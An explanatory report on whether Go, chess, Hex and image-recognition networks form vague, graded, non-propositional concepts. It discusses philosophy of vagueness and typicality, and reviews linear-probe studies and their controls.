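# Vague and non-propositional concepts in artificial neural networks: the evidence from Go-playing and image-recognition models

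## Concepts, propositions, vagueness and activations

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a name for the thing in it, by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. Networks can recognise images, and they form the core of the programs that play the board game Go better than any person does. Programmers do not give them definitions of a cat or a good move. People are somewhat similar, in that most can recognise a cat at a glance but could not define one, and Go players talk about "good shape" without being able to say exactly what it is. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have asked whether trained networks develop anything like these human concepts, that is, internal patterns that are general and graded, spread over many units, and not structured like sentences.

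### A wall of stones and a wide cup

Two people play Go by placing black and white stones in turn on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Players call a group "thick" when it is solid enough to be safe from attack and strong enough to influence the empty board around it.

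In May 2010 an amateur who writes as Tryphon posted a position from an unfinished game to an online Go forum, under the title *Don't use thickness to make territory* (2010). Tryphon had a wall of white stones near the upper right corner, regarded it as thick, and asked where to play next, given the proverb in the title. Several people began by criticizing the wall. One player pointed to an empty point at its edge where a black stone could cut White's stones apart. Another would not have called the position thick. A third, ranked 2 dan (a strong amateur), showed how Black could prepare the cut with a move near the edge of the board, and thought the result would be "very annoying" for White but not a disaster. Tryphon agreed and asked everyone to imagine a white stone on the cutting point, and much of the later discussion treated the wall as sound.

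Nobody in the thread gave a definition or asked for one. The players looked at the position, formed an opinion, and could support it by pointing to something on the board. Thickness is hard to define more precisely. In another discussion on the same forum, *Re: Terms*, Boidhre granted that players could probably agree on several conditions that every thick group must meet. But he expected that some groups nobody would call thick would meet them too, so players would still have to judge each case. Other players treat thickness as a matter of degree. A contributor to *Playing thick* reports that the Go writer Yokota distinguishes two Japanese words, atsumi and atsusa, which translators tend to render alike as "thickness", and rates atsumi from one to four stars. On this scale, even a single stone has some atsumi, but it is too early to use a position with one or two stars as thickness.

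Words for kitchenware raise the same difficulty. If a round vessel has a handle and is one and a half times as wide as it is deep, some people would call it a cup, some would call it a bowl, and some would hesitate. In the 1970s the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of such in-between vessels and asked them for a name. A viewer who hesitates can see the handle, the curve of the side and the width of the mouth, and measuring them would not settle which word to use. Knowing that the boundary is vague may be part of knowing the word. Elaine Andersen's *Cups and glasses* (Cambridge University Press, published online 2008) started from the hypothesis that children at first give words like "cup" a sharp boundary, based on one or two visible features, and learn only later that the boundary is vague.

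### Concepts, propositions and nonconceptual content

In this report, a concept is a mental or internal item that groups different things as the same kind and can be reused across situations. The concept of a cup covers both a chipped mug and a porcelain cup, and it can be used to find, order or count cups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cognitive science treats concepts as items inside a mind by default, though some philosophers treat them as abstract objects. For networks, this report uses the weaker term "concept-like representation" to mean a pattern inside a network that does some of what a concept does, without specifying how much.

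A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as the claim that a particular group of Go stones is alive (safe from capture). A concept such as "cup" is neither true nor false on its own, but it can be part of a proposition. A non-propositional representation has content that is not structured like a statement. For example, a street map shows where buildings stand relative to one another, but no part of it works as a subject or a predicate. Images are also non-propositional, and a player's feel for a position may be too.

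Nonconceptual content is a different notion, despite the similar name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*, the central idea is that a mental state can represent the world even if its owner lacks the concepts needed to specify what it represents. For example, most people can tell apart more shades of red than they have concepts for. In 1988, Tim Crane argued from the waterfall illusion, in which a stationary object seems to move and stay still at the same time after one has stared at moving water. He reasoned that nobody can believe a plain contradiction, so the content of such an experience cannot be conceptual. Hugh Mellor disputed the argument that same year.

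Whether a content is propositional depends on its structure, while whether it is conceptual depends on which concepts its owner must have, so a content can be either one without the other. On Robert Stalnaker's account, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, roughly all the ways things could be in which it is true. Few believers understand the concept of a possible world, so on this account every content is nonconceptual, even the content of ordinary beliefs, which is clearly propositional. A hiker's sketch map that marks a ford and a ruined chapel, by contrast, does not have the structure of a statement, but only someone with the concepts of a ford and a chapel could make full use of it.

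Richard Heck drew a further distinction in 2000. A state may count as nonconceptual because a system can be in it without having the relevant concepts, or because its content is of a special type that does not have concepts as parts. Suppose a researcher finds that some layer of a Go network carries the information that a group is in atari, meaning that the opponent threatens to capture it on the next move. The researcher supplies the word "atari", and the network may carry the information without having a concept of atari. The layer's state would then be nonconceptual in the first sense, but this leaves open what type of content it has.

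Theories also differ on what a concept consists of. On the classical view, it is a definition, a set of conditions that all members and only members meet. Definitions of everyday kinds tend to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of defining a tiger as a large black and orange feline, which would exclude albino tigers. On the prototype view, people store a summary of the typical member and judge new things by their similarity to it. On the exemplar view, they store particular examples, such as a certain metal spoon and a certain wooden one, and judge new things by their similarity to those. Explaining the experimental data may well require both prototypes and exemplars, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts*.

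### Vagueness, graded membership, typicality and uncertainty

A term is vague if it has borderline cases and no clear point at which it stops applying. "Tall" is the standard example. In *Vagueness* (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, 2026), Paul Égré points out that there is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 cm is tall. Vague terms also give rise to the paradox of the heap. Ten thousand grains make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, but one grain does not make a heap.

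Uncertainty about a sharp fact can feel much like vagueness to the person who is unsure. Égré contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings" with "Mary has many siblings". A listener may not know whether either is true. Counting her siblings settles the first, but it can still be unclear whether she has many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls borderline cases "inquiry resistant". Some philosophers hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate, but even on their view better measurement would not find them. Both kinds of uncertainty arise with Tryphon's wall. The rules determine whether Black's cut would capture any stones against the best defence, however hard that is to work out. But even for a player who has worked out every line, there may be no yes or no answer to whether a wall with that defect still counts as thick.

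Graded membership means belonging to a category to a degree, usually written as a number from 0 to 1. An elevator, for example, is perhaps a vehicle to a middling degree. People disagree about such cases, and Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg found in 1978 that individuals were also inconsistent in their own judgements. One way to derive degrees is to let the threshold for membership vary. In Égré's illustration, the threshold for "tall" follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and a person's degree of tallness is the probability that their height exceeds the threshold. This probability rises smoothly from about 0.08 at 173 cm to 0.5 at 180 cm and 0.84 at 185 cm. Some theories of vague terms do not use degrees.

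Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge something to be. English speakers rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, though hardly anyone doubts that a penguin is a bird. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith concluded from such cases in 1997 that typicality and degree of membership reflect different psychological processes. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, replies that this does not follow, because two measures can depend on the same quantity and still behave differently. Let *s* be the similarity of an item to the prototype of a category. Then typicality *T* and membership *M* are

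*T* = *t*(*s*)  and  *M* = *m*(*s*),

where neither function ever falls as *s* rises. In the simplest version *T* climbs in a straight line. *M* stays near 0 while similarity is low, climbs through a borderline region and levels off near 1. Robins and penguins both lie on the upper plateau of *M*, and robins lie further up the line for *T*.

Hampton compared the model with McCloskey and Glucksberg's data on 482 items in 17 categories, taking the proportion of yes answers to "is it a member?" as *M* and the average rating as *T*, and the curve fitted well. But the proportion of yes answers is an imperfect measure of degree. If 60% of people call an elevator a vehicle, everyone might find it a borderline case, or 60% might have a sharp concept that includes elevators and 40% one that excludes them. Individuals' inconsistent answers suggest that differences between sharp concepts are not the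 whole explanation. Hampton also sets aside known cases in which typicality and categorisation diverge. The results are therefore good evidence that a single scale of similarity can produce both measures, but weaker evidence that it always does.

The same care is needed with networks. A pattern of activity that is stronger for robins than for penguins tracks how typical each bird is, but it does not show that the network treats penguins as only partly birds.

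### From an input to probabilities

A network consists of units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number. When the network runs, every unit takes the activations of the units that feed into it, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*a*ⱼ = *f*(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ)

The function might, for example, replace every negative sum with zero. In an image classifier, the first activations are the brightness values of the pixels, and each later layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer.

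An activation vector is the list of numbers that the units of one layer produce for one input. If the layer has 1,000 units, these numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Two photographs of cups give two points in this space. Much of the research on concepts in networks amounts to studying where such points lie.

The final layer computes one score for each class, which engineers call a logit, and converts the scores *z* into probabilities:

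*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the drawing of the wide cup scores 2.0 for "cup", 1.6 for "bowl" and −1.0 for "vase". The probabilities are then 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03, and the program prints "cup".

Vagueness does not disappear in the process. Égré mentions close scores between classes, new items for which even the best class has a very low probability, and the need to choose a cut-off, which depends partly on the harms and benefits of each decision. Another problem is that a probability like 0.58 can result from a clear picture of an in-between vessel or from a badly blurred photograph of an ordinary cup, where the only problem is poor evidence. The probability alone does not separate these cases, which is one reason to look at the activations as well.

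The weights start as random numbers, and training changes them. The training program feeds in an image, compares the output with a label given by a person, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would raise the score of the right class and lower the others. It usually calculates these adjustments by backpropagation, and training typically takes hundreds of thousands of rounds. Afterwards the weights stay fixed and only the activations differ from one input to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism presents networks as especially well suited to graded categories, because they can pick up statistical patterns that would be very hard to express as rules. This is a reason to expect graded representations in a trained network, but it takes an experiment to find them in a particular one.

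A policy network for Go does the same kind of computation, but its input is the board, represented as a stack of 19-by-19 grids of ones and zeros. One grid marks the player's own stones, another the opponent's, and others can hold the positions of a few moves ago. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used 17 such grids. Most of its layers had 256 units for every point of the board, so one activation vector contained 92,416 numbers. The network outputs 362 scores, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing, and the formula above turns them into a probability for each move. A second output estimates who will win. The original AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned to match the move choices of its own search.

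An image classifier has an output for "cup" because people labelled pictures of cups, whereas an ordinary Go network has no output for "thick" and is trained without the word. Researchers therefore have to look among the network's activations for something that corresponds to thickness. If something does, it presumably formed because it helped the network predict moves or results.

Go programs also seldom play straight from the policy network. They add a tree search, a step-by-step exploration of future moves. AlphaGo Zero's search runs down one line of play after another from the current position, and at each step it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

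*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*)).

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average estimated result of the lines through *a*, *P*(*a*) is the probability from the policy network, *N* is the total number of tries from that position, *n*(*a*) is the number of those tries that went to *a*, and *c* is a constant. The search therefore tries high-probability moves early, and a move's bonus shrinks as it is tried more. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates the result there, and the search updates the averages for the moves that led to it. After many such runs, the program plays a move it has tried often, normally the one it has tried most.

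A program that repairs Tryphon's wall in time may thus do so because the search played out Black's cut and scored the outcome, rather than because the network represents anything like thickness. Strong play by the whole program is therefore weak evidence about what the network represents. Experiments that test the network alone, or that separate its contribution from the search's, provide better evidence.

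### Five questions

No single experiment could show that a network has vague, non-propositional concepts. The question splits into five smaller ones, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. For example, a network might use a fully general representation of thickness that is all or nothing rather than vague.

1. Is the representation general? A representation of thickness should be present for thick groups of many shapes, in either colour and in any part of the board, including positions unlike those in the training data. A store of memorised patterns would fail here.
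2. Is it graded? Its strength should take intermediate values for intermediate cases. To count as evidence about membership, those values must reflect more than typicality or a poor view of a clear case.
3. Is it distributed? In a distributed representation many units carry the content together, and each of them also helps to carry others. The opposite would be a single unit that is active for cups and for nothing else.
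4. Does the network use it? Activations can contain information that has no effect on the output. Finding out takes an intervention, an experiment that changes the activations and observes what happens to the output.
5. Is it non-propositional? A representation can be spread over thousands of units and still have the structure of a statement at a higher level of description. Some connectionists expect just that, since they regard the brain's own network as the machinery on which a symbol processor runs, so this question needs tests of its own.

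## Finding players' terms inside Go, chess and Hex networks

Researchers usually look for a concept like thickness in a Go network's activations by training a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts one property from the activation vectors. In 2021 and 2022, three groups used probes to look for players' concepts in chess, Go and Hex networks. Nobody seems to have published a larger study of Go since.

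### How a linear probe works

The researcher first freezes the network, so that its weights no longer change, then runs thousands of positions through it and records the activation vector *h* that one layer produces for each. Every position also needs a label, for example 1 if some group is in atari and 0 if none is. The probe is a single formula,

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),  where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)).

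Here *w* contains one weight for each unit of the layer, *w* · *h* is the sum of each activation times its weight, and *b* is a constant. σ turns the total, *w* · *h* + *b*, into a number between 0 and 1. For a layer of only two units with activations 2.0 and 0.5, a probe with weights 1.2 and −0.8 and a constant of −1 would give a total of 1.0 and a *p* of 0.73. A fitting program adjusts *w* and *b* to bring *p* close to 1 for the positive positions and close to 0 for the negative ones. Finally, the researcher scores the probe on positions that were not used in the fitting. This matters because a probe for one layer of AlphaGo Zero would have 92,416 weights, enough to memorise a great many positions.

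Researchers keep the probe simple because a large network used as a probe could learn to spot atari by itself, and its success would reveal little about the network under study. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, so the network must already have done most of the computation needed to recognize atari. No layer can contain more information about a position than the board does, but a layer can make that information easier to use. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, draw a comparison with an encrypted image, which contains exactly what the original contains but is much harder to use. A linear probe detects whether a layer has the information in a form that a weighted sum can read.

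The Go study scores its probes by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher *p* than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose there are five held-out positions. Two contain an atari, and the probe gives them 0.9 and 0.4. The other three do not, and get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive case scores higher in five of the six possible positive-negative pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A probe that always answers "no" does no better than guessing on AUC, although its plain accuracy would be well over 90% for a word that appears in only a few comments out of a hundred.

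### Thirty Go terms in reviewers' comments

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, labelled Go positions using the words in players' comments on them. From 1994 to 2016, volunteers on the Go Teaching Ladder website reviewed other members' games move by move. Reviewers had to have a higher rating than the player. The researchers collected 9,524 reviewed games on full 19-by-19 boards, with 458,182 comments of typically about 14 words. From an online glossary they picked the 30 Go terms that occur most often in the comments, and they labelled each position according to whether its comment contains each term. For example, the label for "sente" is 1 if the comment contains that word and 0 otherwise. They did the same with 60 control words. Half of these were the most frequent words in the comments, such as "the" and "white", and the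 other half, such as "looking" and "possibility", were about as frequent as the Go terms.

They probed two policy networks. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played on a Go server at the level of 1 kyu, just below the amateur dan ranks. The other came from ELF OpenGo, an open-source program similar to AlphaGo Zero that learned by reinforcement learning. They trained a separate probe for each term at each layer, using nine tenths of the data for training and the remaining tenth for testing, and repeated this until every tenth had been used for testing. A term's score is the average AUC at its best layer. The table lists half of the 30 terms.

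| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Reinforcement network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| fuseki | the opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| ko | a capture that could repeat forever | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| influence | long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| thickness | strength of a group | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| wall | stones in a row | 0.70 | 0.74 |
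| atari | threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| eye | empty space that one colour surrounds | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| cut | a move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| alive | safe from capture | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| aji | possibilities left in a position | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| shape | quality of a group's arrangement | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| force | requiring an immediate answer | 0.58 | 0.58 |
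| up | toward the centre of the board | 0.56 | 0.58 |

As a group, the Go terms were easier to predict than the control words (*p* = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵). They were also easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from a copy of it with random weights, so the result depended partly on training. Words that were easy to predict from one trained network were usually easy to predict from the other, with a correlation of 0.97. The remaining differences may arise because the imitation network receives information about ko and about each group's liberties (the empty points next to it), whereas ELF OpenGo receives a partial history of the game.

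The control word "opponents" is a reason to be cautious about single entries in the table. It scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than "ko" in both networks. Every position has an opponent, so the probe cannot have been detecting the presence of one. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that some control words correlate with particular Go concepts. Perhaps reviewers write "opponents" mostly in certain situations, and the probe recognises those situations. Similarly, "pincer" and "fuseki" both belong to the early game, so the probe could be detecting that there are few stones on the board.

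The researchers also wrote rules that label four patterns directly from the board. A wall is four or more stones of one colour in an unbroken row or column, and an eye is an empty region surrounded by stones of only one colour. The other two rules mark cuts and ladder moves, which start or continue a zigzag chase that can cross the whole board. Probes did far better on these labels, with average AUCs of 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for words from comments. Probes for the rule-defined patterns worked best on early layers, while those for most of the words worked best on middle to late layers.

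### Vague terms or noisy comments?

The lower scores for vague terms don't show that the networks represent vague concepts less clearly than sharp patterns. Tomlin and colleagues wrote no rules for "sente" or "influence" because they considered such terms too vague, and these terms are among those with the lower scores. But three of the four rule-defined patterns, walls, eyes and cuts, are also on the list of words, and as words they score between 0.64 and 0.74. The positions and networks are the same, so most of the gap between rule-defined patterns and words must come from the labels. Among the words, sharp terms also score no higher than vague ones. "Atari" has an exact definition but scores slightly lower than "thickness", and "alive" scores about the same as "sente".

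The comments are a poor guide to what is on the board. Reviewers discuss captures that never happened, and they often pass over an atari because both players can see it. A comment that a group has no thickness still counts as a mention of thickness. The effect on the scores can be large. Suppose that half of all positions contain an atari and that a probe detects every one without error. Reviewers mention atari in 10% of the positions that have one and in 2% of those that do not. If the AUC counts ties as half, this perfect detector gets 0.68, almost exactly what the imitation network got. (The percentages are invented, but they are not extreme.)

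So the low scores do not show that the networks represent vague concepts poorly. Some of the noise in the labels may come from careless labelling, but vagueness also produces noise. If a wall is a borderline case of thickness, one reviewer will use the word and another will not, and no probe can predict both. To separate the two effects, researchers would need several reviewers to label the same positions. If the reviewers agreed about atari but not about thickness, the highest score a probe could reach would be lower for thickness. A recent chess study, Press and Golubev's *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), suggests that this limit can be quite low. It asked titled chess masters which of two explanations better accounted for the difference between two positions. When two masters judged the same question, they agreed 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by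 chance.

Another way to avoid the noise would be to write rules for the vaguer terms. *Evaluating Go Game Records for Prediction of Player Attributes* (2015) notes that it is generally hard to decide which moves are sente, and uses a simple substitute. It divides a game into local sequences, in which every move is near the one before, and counts a sequence as sente for the player who began it if the other player made its last move, because the first player is then free to play elsewhere. Language models can now write many rules of this sort. In Press and Golubev's method, which also works for Go, they propose short programs that return True or False for a position. One of these programs finds a "bad" minor piece in chess by looking for a knight with few safe squares or a bishop shut in by its own pawns. Labels of this kind would be clean and plentiful, but a program that answers True or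 False has no borderline cases, so a probe trained on these labels would be looking for a related but sharper concept than the one players use.

The layers also don't help much in deciding between vagueness and noise. Tomlin and colleagues take the later peak of the comment words as a sign that reviewers describe high-level patterns that are hard to capture in rules. They may be right, but most of the 30 terms peak later, including exact ones, so the later peak probably reflects the difference between a board pattern and a reason to comment on it more than the difference between sharp and vague terms.

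### Chess concepts as numbers

In the chess study, programs labelled the positions, which avoided errors by careless commentators. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a real number. For the bishop pair, the function returns 1 if the player has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 if not. For looser ideas such as mobility, king safety and threats, it returns a score, using formulas that the chess engine Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate positions. The researchers added 116 functions of their own, many for specific features such as forks and pins.

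The network came from AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero that plays chess as well as Go. It had learned entirely from games against itself, so if its activations match human concepts, it did not learn those concepts from human games or labels.

For graded concepts the probe drops the function σ and predicts the score directly as *w* · *h* + *b*. The fitting program minimises

(1/*N*) Σₙ (*w* · *h*ₙ + *b* − *c*ₙ)² + λ Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ| + λ|*b*|,

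where *c*ₙ is the concept's value in position *n*. The first term is the average squared error. The rest is a penalty on large weights, and it pushes most of them to exactly zero, so that the probe relies on a small part of the layer's 16,384 activations. Researchers call this a sparse probe. They measure its success by

*r*² = 1 − Σ (*c* − *ĉ*)² / Σ (*c* − *c̄*)²,

where *ĉ* is the prediction and *c̄* the average value. Perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

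McGrath and colleagues fitted these probes to positions from human games, for each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during a million training steps. Their accuracy in predicting Stockfish's overall evaluation was very low at first and rose substantially only after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, *r*² was above 0.75 from the tenth layer on, and it hardly changed after 128,000. Accuracy for many other concepts started to rise at around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. The probes detected the opponent's checkmate threats more accurately from one layer to the next. The score for threats in general peaked in an early layer and then fell steeply, either because the network used the information and then dropped it, or because later layers stored it in a form that no weighted sum can read. The probes could hardly detect a few concepts,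 including the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop.

These results bear more directly on graded representation than the Go results do. An AUC depends only on the order of positive and negative cases, whereas a high *r*² requires accurate predictions of the values in between. The chess network's activations evidently contain a graded quantity that follows Stockfish's evaluation over much of its range. But representing a graded quantity is not enough for having a vague concept. A system could represent everyone's height to the centimetre and still lack the vague concept "tall", because it has no notion of who counts as tall.

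The sparse probes needed only a small share of a layer's units to predict many concepts well, so McGrath and colleagues think that parts of the network specialise. They also point out that the sparsity penalty makes it harder for the probe to detect concepts that many units carry together, and that this may be why threats scored rather low. Sparse probes are therefore poorly suited to finding distributed representations, but a good score from one is evidence that a concept is fairly concentrated.

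Low scores are even harder to interpret when a concept includes a judgement. Stockfish's score for threats depends on both which threats exist and how serious its programmers considered them, so a probe could score low even if the network registered every threat but weighed them differently. The researchers found a clear disagreement of this kind in the positions where the probe for the overall evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. The disagreement was greatest halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore such moments because its search plays out the exchange before applying the formula. The errors therefore had a common cause. The researchers add that there is no clear *r*² threshold between 0 and 1 at which a concept becomes definitely present.

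### Shuffled boards and other controls

A good score may also have little to do with what the network learned. The study of Hex addressed this problem most carefully. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board, and each tries to build an unbroken chain between two opposite sides. Players know many useful templates, such as the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces through the other.

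Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, probed an AlphaZero-style network for nine such concepts, using about 2,500 generated boards for each. The negative examples had the same statistics as the positive ones, but the template's pieces were in random places. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, so that a scrambled board still contained all the information but no longer meant anything in Hex. They ran the scrambled boards through the network and trained new probes with the original labels. A probe's selectivity is the accuracy on real boards minus the accuracy on scrambled ones. They adapted this measure from the "control tasks" of the language researchers John Hewitt and Percy Liang.

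Selectivity was high for templates that already reached the edges of the board, where using them wins the game, and slightly lower for templates in open play. Probes detected the edge templates best in the last layers and the open-play templates best in the middle layers. Two ladder concepts show why the subtraction is needed. Probes detected them with high accuracy, which alone would have looked like strong evidence, but they did almost as well on scrambled boards, perhaps because these patterns occur only along the edge and have few possible forms.

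Other studies use different controls for the same purpose. Tomlin and colleagues compared their network with an untrained one, and McGrath and colleagues trained probes on the raw input and on random numbers. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a study of how a language model represents properties of a game board, shuffles the labels. The average AUC with shuffled labels was 0.50, the level expected by chance, but the highest was 0.61, so a single score of 0.6 in a data set of that size could be luck.

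Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to place every probe score between two reference points. The floor is the score that a predictor can reach from some simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

*U* = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg applied this to well-known probes of Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. In Othello, a move can flip discs to the other colour. One group had trained linear probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty, and these reached an accuracy of 0.74. But a predictor that knows who placed each disc and ignores flips reaches 0.80, so *U* is −0.30 and the probe is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. A second group trained linear probes for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" instead, which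 reached 0.99 and recovered 92% of the gap. The network therefore did represent the flipped discs, but as "mine" or "theirs" rather than black or white.

The Go study has no such ceiling, so its middling scores are hard to interpret. If the floor for "sente" were an AUC of 0.55 and the best possible prediction of reviewers' words were 0.70, ELF OpenGo's score of 0.66 would be 73% of the way from floor to ceiling. If the ceiling were 0.95, it would be only about 28% of the way.

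### Probing in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on chess. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They looked for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, in positions that experts had labelled. To test whether the concepts were general, they had experts label 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that starts with the pieces behind the pawns in random order. Their best probe recognised knight outposts with 84% accuracy in ordinary chess, but only 72% when they trained it on ordinary chess and tested it on Chess960. Probe accuracy also fell from roughly 80–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18.

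Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its later layers drift toward "alien" representations, but their results also fit milder readings. A probe trained and tested only on Chess960 also got 72% on knight outposts, so the probe from ordinary chess transferred about as well as one made for Chess960, though the Chess960 probe was trained on very few positions (240). The drop in probe accuracy in later layers resembles what happened to threats in AlphaZero, and could reflect a change in how the network encodes the concept. A more flexible probe might have settled this. The one they tried did worse than the linear probes almost throughout, but it took about 80,000 inputs per position and may have had too few training examples.

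There is little evidence on Go. The related work section of *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) cites several studies of concepts and look-ahead in chess networks but only one study of Go, which measured how far the moves ranked highest by intermediate layers differ from the final choice. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (September 2026) used Go activations for another purpose. It connected a language model to the frozen Go program KataGo and trained the language model to predict the moves of human players. The largest model predicted 50% of the moves of 5-dan amateurs when it had access to KataGo's activations, and 39% when it got KataGo's top-ranked moves as text instead. The activations evidently contain information about human play that a list of good moves leaves out, but the experiment does not identify that information as shape, thickness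 or any other named concept.

Some evidence also suggests that players' terms are not always the right ones to look for. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), researchers extracted combinations of stones that strongly affected a Go network's estimate of who was winning, and showed them to a professional player. Some fitted the professional's understanding, but others made no sense, such as two overlapping sets of three stones, one of which counted heavily for White and the other for Black. A probe could not have found these, because it can find only what the researcher has already named and labelled. Later work on AlphaZero searched for concepts without names.

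### Information that the network may not use

The probe is a tool that the researcher adds. Nothing in the network itself computes *w* · *h* + *b*, and later layers may not use the direction that *w* picks out. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) states that a successful probe means only that "an auxiliary predictor can recover" some information from the activations.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether the accuracy of linear probes for a concept shows how important the concept is for playing strength. They used Stockfish's neural network, which scores positions for the engine's search. They trained several versions of it, each without any positions that showed a certain concept, such as only one side having a pair of bishops, and measured from games how much each omission weakened the network. They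 also included a concept that ought to be worthless, having exactly five pawns on dark squares. Probe accuracy was a somewhat unreliable guide to a concept's importance.

Researchers studying Hex and Go networks also distinguish between encoding a concept and acting on it. Lovering and colleagues tested their Hex network separately for each, and *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tests a Go-playing language model on atari and sente.

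Even if the network uses the direction that a probe has found, that direction may represent something other than the concept. McGrath and colleagues admit that they cannot tell a concept from a confounder, something that merely goes along with it. In Go, thick groups often contain walls and usually have influence, so a probe for "thickness" could do fairly well by detecting long rows of stones. "Thickness", "wall" and "influence" have nearly the same scores, but that alone does not show that their probes detect the same thing. A better check would be to test the "thickness" probe on compact thick groups and on long walls full of cutting points, like the one that Tryphon posted.

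### Graded scores for sharp properties

A probe also cannot show by itself that a concept is graded, because the function σ returns a number between 0 and 1 whatever the property. A probe for atari might give 0.97 for one position, 0.08 for another and 0.55 for a third with an unusual tangle of stones. A group is either in atari or not, so the 0.55 shows only that the third activation vector lies close to the probe's boundary, perhaps because such tangles are rare in the training games. A 0.55 for thickness is therefore as ambiguous as the image classifier's 0.58 for "cup".

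Something similar applies to one of KataGo's outputs, which assigns each point of the board a value between −1 and +1, where +1 means Black controls the point and −1 means White does. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) describes the values in between as "territorial uncertainty". A value near 0 in the middle of a game means either player could still end up with the point. The rules determine who controls it when the game ends, so the question has a sharp answer that is not yet known.

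A researcher may also probe for a sharp property when the network represents a looser one. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, an article about the open-source program Leela Zero, an expert Go player wrote that networks probably do not count a group's liberties exactly. Strong players care about how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group, including any preparatory moves. These "fighting liberties" can depend on which enemy group is attacking, and their number is not always whole. If the commenter is right, a probe for literal liberties would make errors that look like failures of the network. The same commenter had once visualised the activations of a small network trained only to predict human moves, and found a pattern that any Go player would recognise as territory. The territory finding rests on one person's inspection of pictures,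 and the remark about liberties is only an expectation.

A better test of gradedness would need graded judgements from people. Several strong players could rate the same groups for thickness, perhaps on the writer Yokota's scale of one to four stars. A researcher would then train the probe only on the clearest cases and check whether it scores groups with two or three stars in between and in the right order. Repeating this with atari, in positions equally unfamiliar to the network, would show how much of the gradation is mere uncertainty. None of the Go studies has ratings like these.

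## Comparing image models with human typicality, disagreement and similarity judgements

Researchers have collected many graded human judgements of photographs, which the Go studies lack. People have rated how typical pictured objects are, sorted thousands of blurry images into categories, and picked the odd one out of three objects more than a million times. Researchers have compared each kind of judgement with the outputs or activations of image networks. The networks' results match human judgements much better than chance, though usually less well than people's judgements match each other.

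### Typicality ratings for bananas and teapots

In *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) tested whether networks trained only to name objects also ranked them by typicality as people do. They chose eight everyday categories, such as bananas, coffee mugs and teapots, and found 16 new photographs for each. Every photograph showed one large object from a standard angle with nothing in front of it, so a low rating was unlikely to reflect a poor view. Thirty people in the United States rated from 1 to 7 how well each photograph fitted their idea or image of the category.

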